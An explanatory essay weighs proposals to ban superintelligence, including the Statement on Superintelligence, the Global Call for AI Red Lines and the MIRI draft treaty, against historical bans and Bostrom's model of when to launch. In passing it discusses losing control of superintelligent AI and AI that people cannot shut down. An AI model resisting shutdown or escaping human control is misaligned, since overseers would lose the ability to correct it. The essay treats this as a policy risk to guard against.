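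Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its framework's commitments because it didn't understand the danger well enough. Yet in the same framework it promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood danger should raise the estimate of total risk rather than be left out of it.

None of the frameworks set a numerical tolerance, so this criticism doesn't show that such a tolerance creates false confidence. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the residual risk they accept. They expect honest risk estimates to be high enough to turn investors and policymakers against further development.

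A ban still requires judgment about risk, since somebody has to choose the limit. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They deliberately guessed low enough that it would have been illegal to train existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The advantage of a ban is that governments make this judgment once, in a negotiation, instead of relying on a company with money at stake to make it before every release.

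### What the proposals ask for

Signers of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, disagree about what it demands. Of two AI researchers who signed, Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures, while Yoshua Bengio called for systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people," a standard close to zero risk. The statement's first condition for lifting its ban is a scientific consensus on safety, which fits Russell's reading better.

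Its second condition, strong public support, is separate from safety, so even a perfectly safe superintelligence would remain banned if the public didn't want it.

The September 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on a set of prohibitions by the end of 2026. By early December they had not. The campaign defines red lines as bans on uses or behaviors too dangerous to allow "under any circumstances," but offers only examples and leaves the choice of bans to governments.

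Some of its examples are clearly defined acts, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others depend on what a system might do. One would ban deploying AI that "facilitates" the development of weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, this could cover an AI chemistry tutor that gave a terrorist slight help, so it comes close to a zero-risk standard. Another would ban developing AI that people can't immediately shut down after losing control of it. In practice, developers would have to show that the off switch works.

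The MIRI draft treaty mainly bans defined acts. It claims only that it would make extinction less likely, not that the remaining risk would be zero. It lets people keep using existing models and allows exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the computing limit. Its possible conditions for ending the halt include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that the methods work.

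| Proposal | Zero risk | Burden of proof | Ban on a defined act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Heavy: scientific consensus, plus public support | Yes, but loosely defined |
| Red lines call | Some examples come close | In some examples | Yes, but governments would choose the acts |
| MIRI draft treaty | No | For mid-sized training runs and for ending the halt | Yes, mainly training above 10^24 operations |

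The proposals also define superintelligence differently. The Future of Life Institute's press release describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The statement's introduction, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans at "essentially all" of them. A system that beat everyone at 60 percent of tasks would meet the first definition but not the second.

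The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the treaty would presume that anyone who broke the computing limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

### Bans that worked and bans that didn't

The ban on leaded petrol is probably the clearest success. American regulators began reducing lead in the 1970s, and refiners had other ways to stop engines from knocking. Inspectors could test a sample from any filling station. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Even this ban has exceptions, since many small aircraft still use leaded fuel and American rules let "unleaded" petrol contain up to 0.05 grams of lead per gallon.

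Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, countries at first agreed only to halve their production of the main ones, CFCs. They did not agree to end production until 1990, when substitutes were on the way. They made exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. They have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty covers.

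Compliance could also be measured from far away. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The ban survived a large violation because scientists could detect the violation and the ozone layer could recover from it.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then secretly ran a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

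Inspections would have been difficult, because the convention allows dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes. A laboratory making a vaccine can look much like one making a weapon. AI research has the same problem, since a single experiment might improve a medical tool or bring superintelligence closer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 includes inspections, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines points out that inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. But Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, so inspections don't guarantee compliance.

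These few well-known cases suggest that a ban is more likely to hold if people have a substitute for the banned thing and outsiders can detect violations. Exceptions for users who had no good substitute also seem to have helped, by giving them less reason to fight the whole ban. The cases can't show how often bans work.

### Vision Zero as a design goal

Under Vision Zero, Sweden's goal of eliminating road deaths, engineers assume that drivers will make mistakes, so they try to keep those mistakes from killing anyone. They set speed limits partly by how much force a human body can survive, so cars should go no faster than about 30 kilometers an hour where they mix with pedestrians. On many rural roads they put cable barriers between opposing lanes, which cut deaths there by roughly three-quarters.

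Sweden's results are good, but they don't show that the goal of zero deaths caused them. Britain, which had no such national goal, cut its road deaths by 51 percent between 1997 and 2019, from 3,599 to 1,752, while Sweden cut its deaths by 59 percent. Sweden also missed its first interim target of at most 270 deaths in 2007, when 471 people died.

An AI regulator could borrow Sweden's approach to road safety by assuming that some users will get around a model's safeguards. It might then require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, so that one failure doesn't lead to an epidemic. The approach would suit misuse better than loss of control over a superintelligence, because Swedish engineers could study hundreds of fatal crashes a year and correct their designs, while a regulator might have no chance to correct anything after losing control of a superintelligence.

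### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a ban has a major downside that its supporters often leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building one to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

Bostrom starts with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 years by curing aging. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when:

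(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The more useful model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk that a launch kills everyone. Each year of waiting makes a launch safer, but about 2.5 percent of the people who might have benefited die before it happens. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch, by Bostrom's formula, is after about nine years, when the risk is still 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is only about eight months, and the risk at launch is again 19 percent. In this model, a higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't lower the risk that people should accept at launch.

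The results depend heavily on whose interests count. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper, he showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction and future people count. In 2026 he also recommends never launching superintelligence if the risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it. MIRI's researchers expect conditions close to these. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly research can make it safer.

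In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live for a thousand years. Häggström also criticizes Bostrom for ignoring consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition.

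Without recommending a particular policy, Bostrom suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready and then perhaps pausing briefly, because researchers will learn most from testing the real system. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably tell when AI is about to become dangerous, so a late pause could easily come too late. They also note that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it, which is much harder than controlling training.

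### Displacement, permanence and the missing judge

A ban in one country may only move the work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries did. They therefore want a worldwide ban, with export controls on chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities that violate it.

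Bostrom worries that strict enforcement could push AI into secret military projects or make the world more totalitarian. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ban, a handful of people might control a superintelligence, which they consider a greater threat to freedom. Both dangers are plausible. Justifying a treaty that lets countries bomb each other's data centers takes better evidence than justifying a limit on lead in petrol.

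A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that when the date for lifting it arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer, and then do the same again. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could block any amendment, which would make the ban hard to lift as well as hard to weaken.

The Statement on Superintelligence makes this more likely because it names no one to decide when scientists have reached a consensus. If consensus required proof of zero risk, the ban would never end, since no developer can provide that proof. Its organizers could solve this by naming a panel and a test. For example, the ban could end when 45 of 50 independent scientists put the risk of extinction below one in a million. But that would make the ban a risk-tolerance standard with a very heavy burden of proof.

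### Which conditions AI meets

A ban on dangerous AI would currently have one important advantage over a ban on biological weapons, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips and a few companies make most of them. Inspectors could probably find large data centers, though less easily than scientists detect CFCs in the air. The advantage will shrink if algorithms keep improving, because small groups will then need fewer chips.

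Some of what the proposals would ban has substitutes. A government can leave nuclear launch decisions to people, and companies can keep using today's models for many tasks. But nothing else available would provide the radical life extension Bostrom hopes for, or the military advantage a government might expect. Countries therefore have a stronger reason to cheat on a ban than they had with leaded petrol.

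Exceptions are easy to write, and the draft treaty already includes them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that political support is missing, but they think leaders would act if they understood the danger.

No AI ban discussed here meets all the conditions. A limit on large training runs would be fairly easy to check but would deny countries something they can't get elsewhere. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would require them to give up little, but outsiders would struggle to verify it. A ban on superintelligence also has to work better than any earlier ban. The ozone layer could recover from years of illegal emissions, but if supporters of a ban are right about superintelligence, a single violation could kill everyone.
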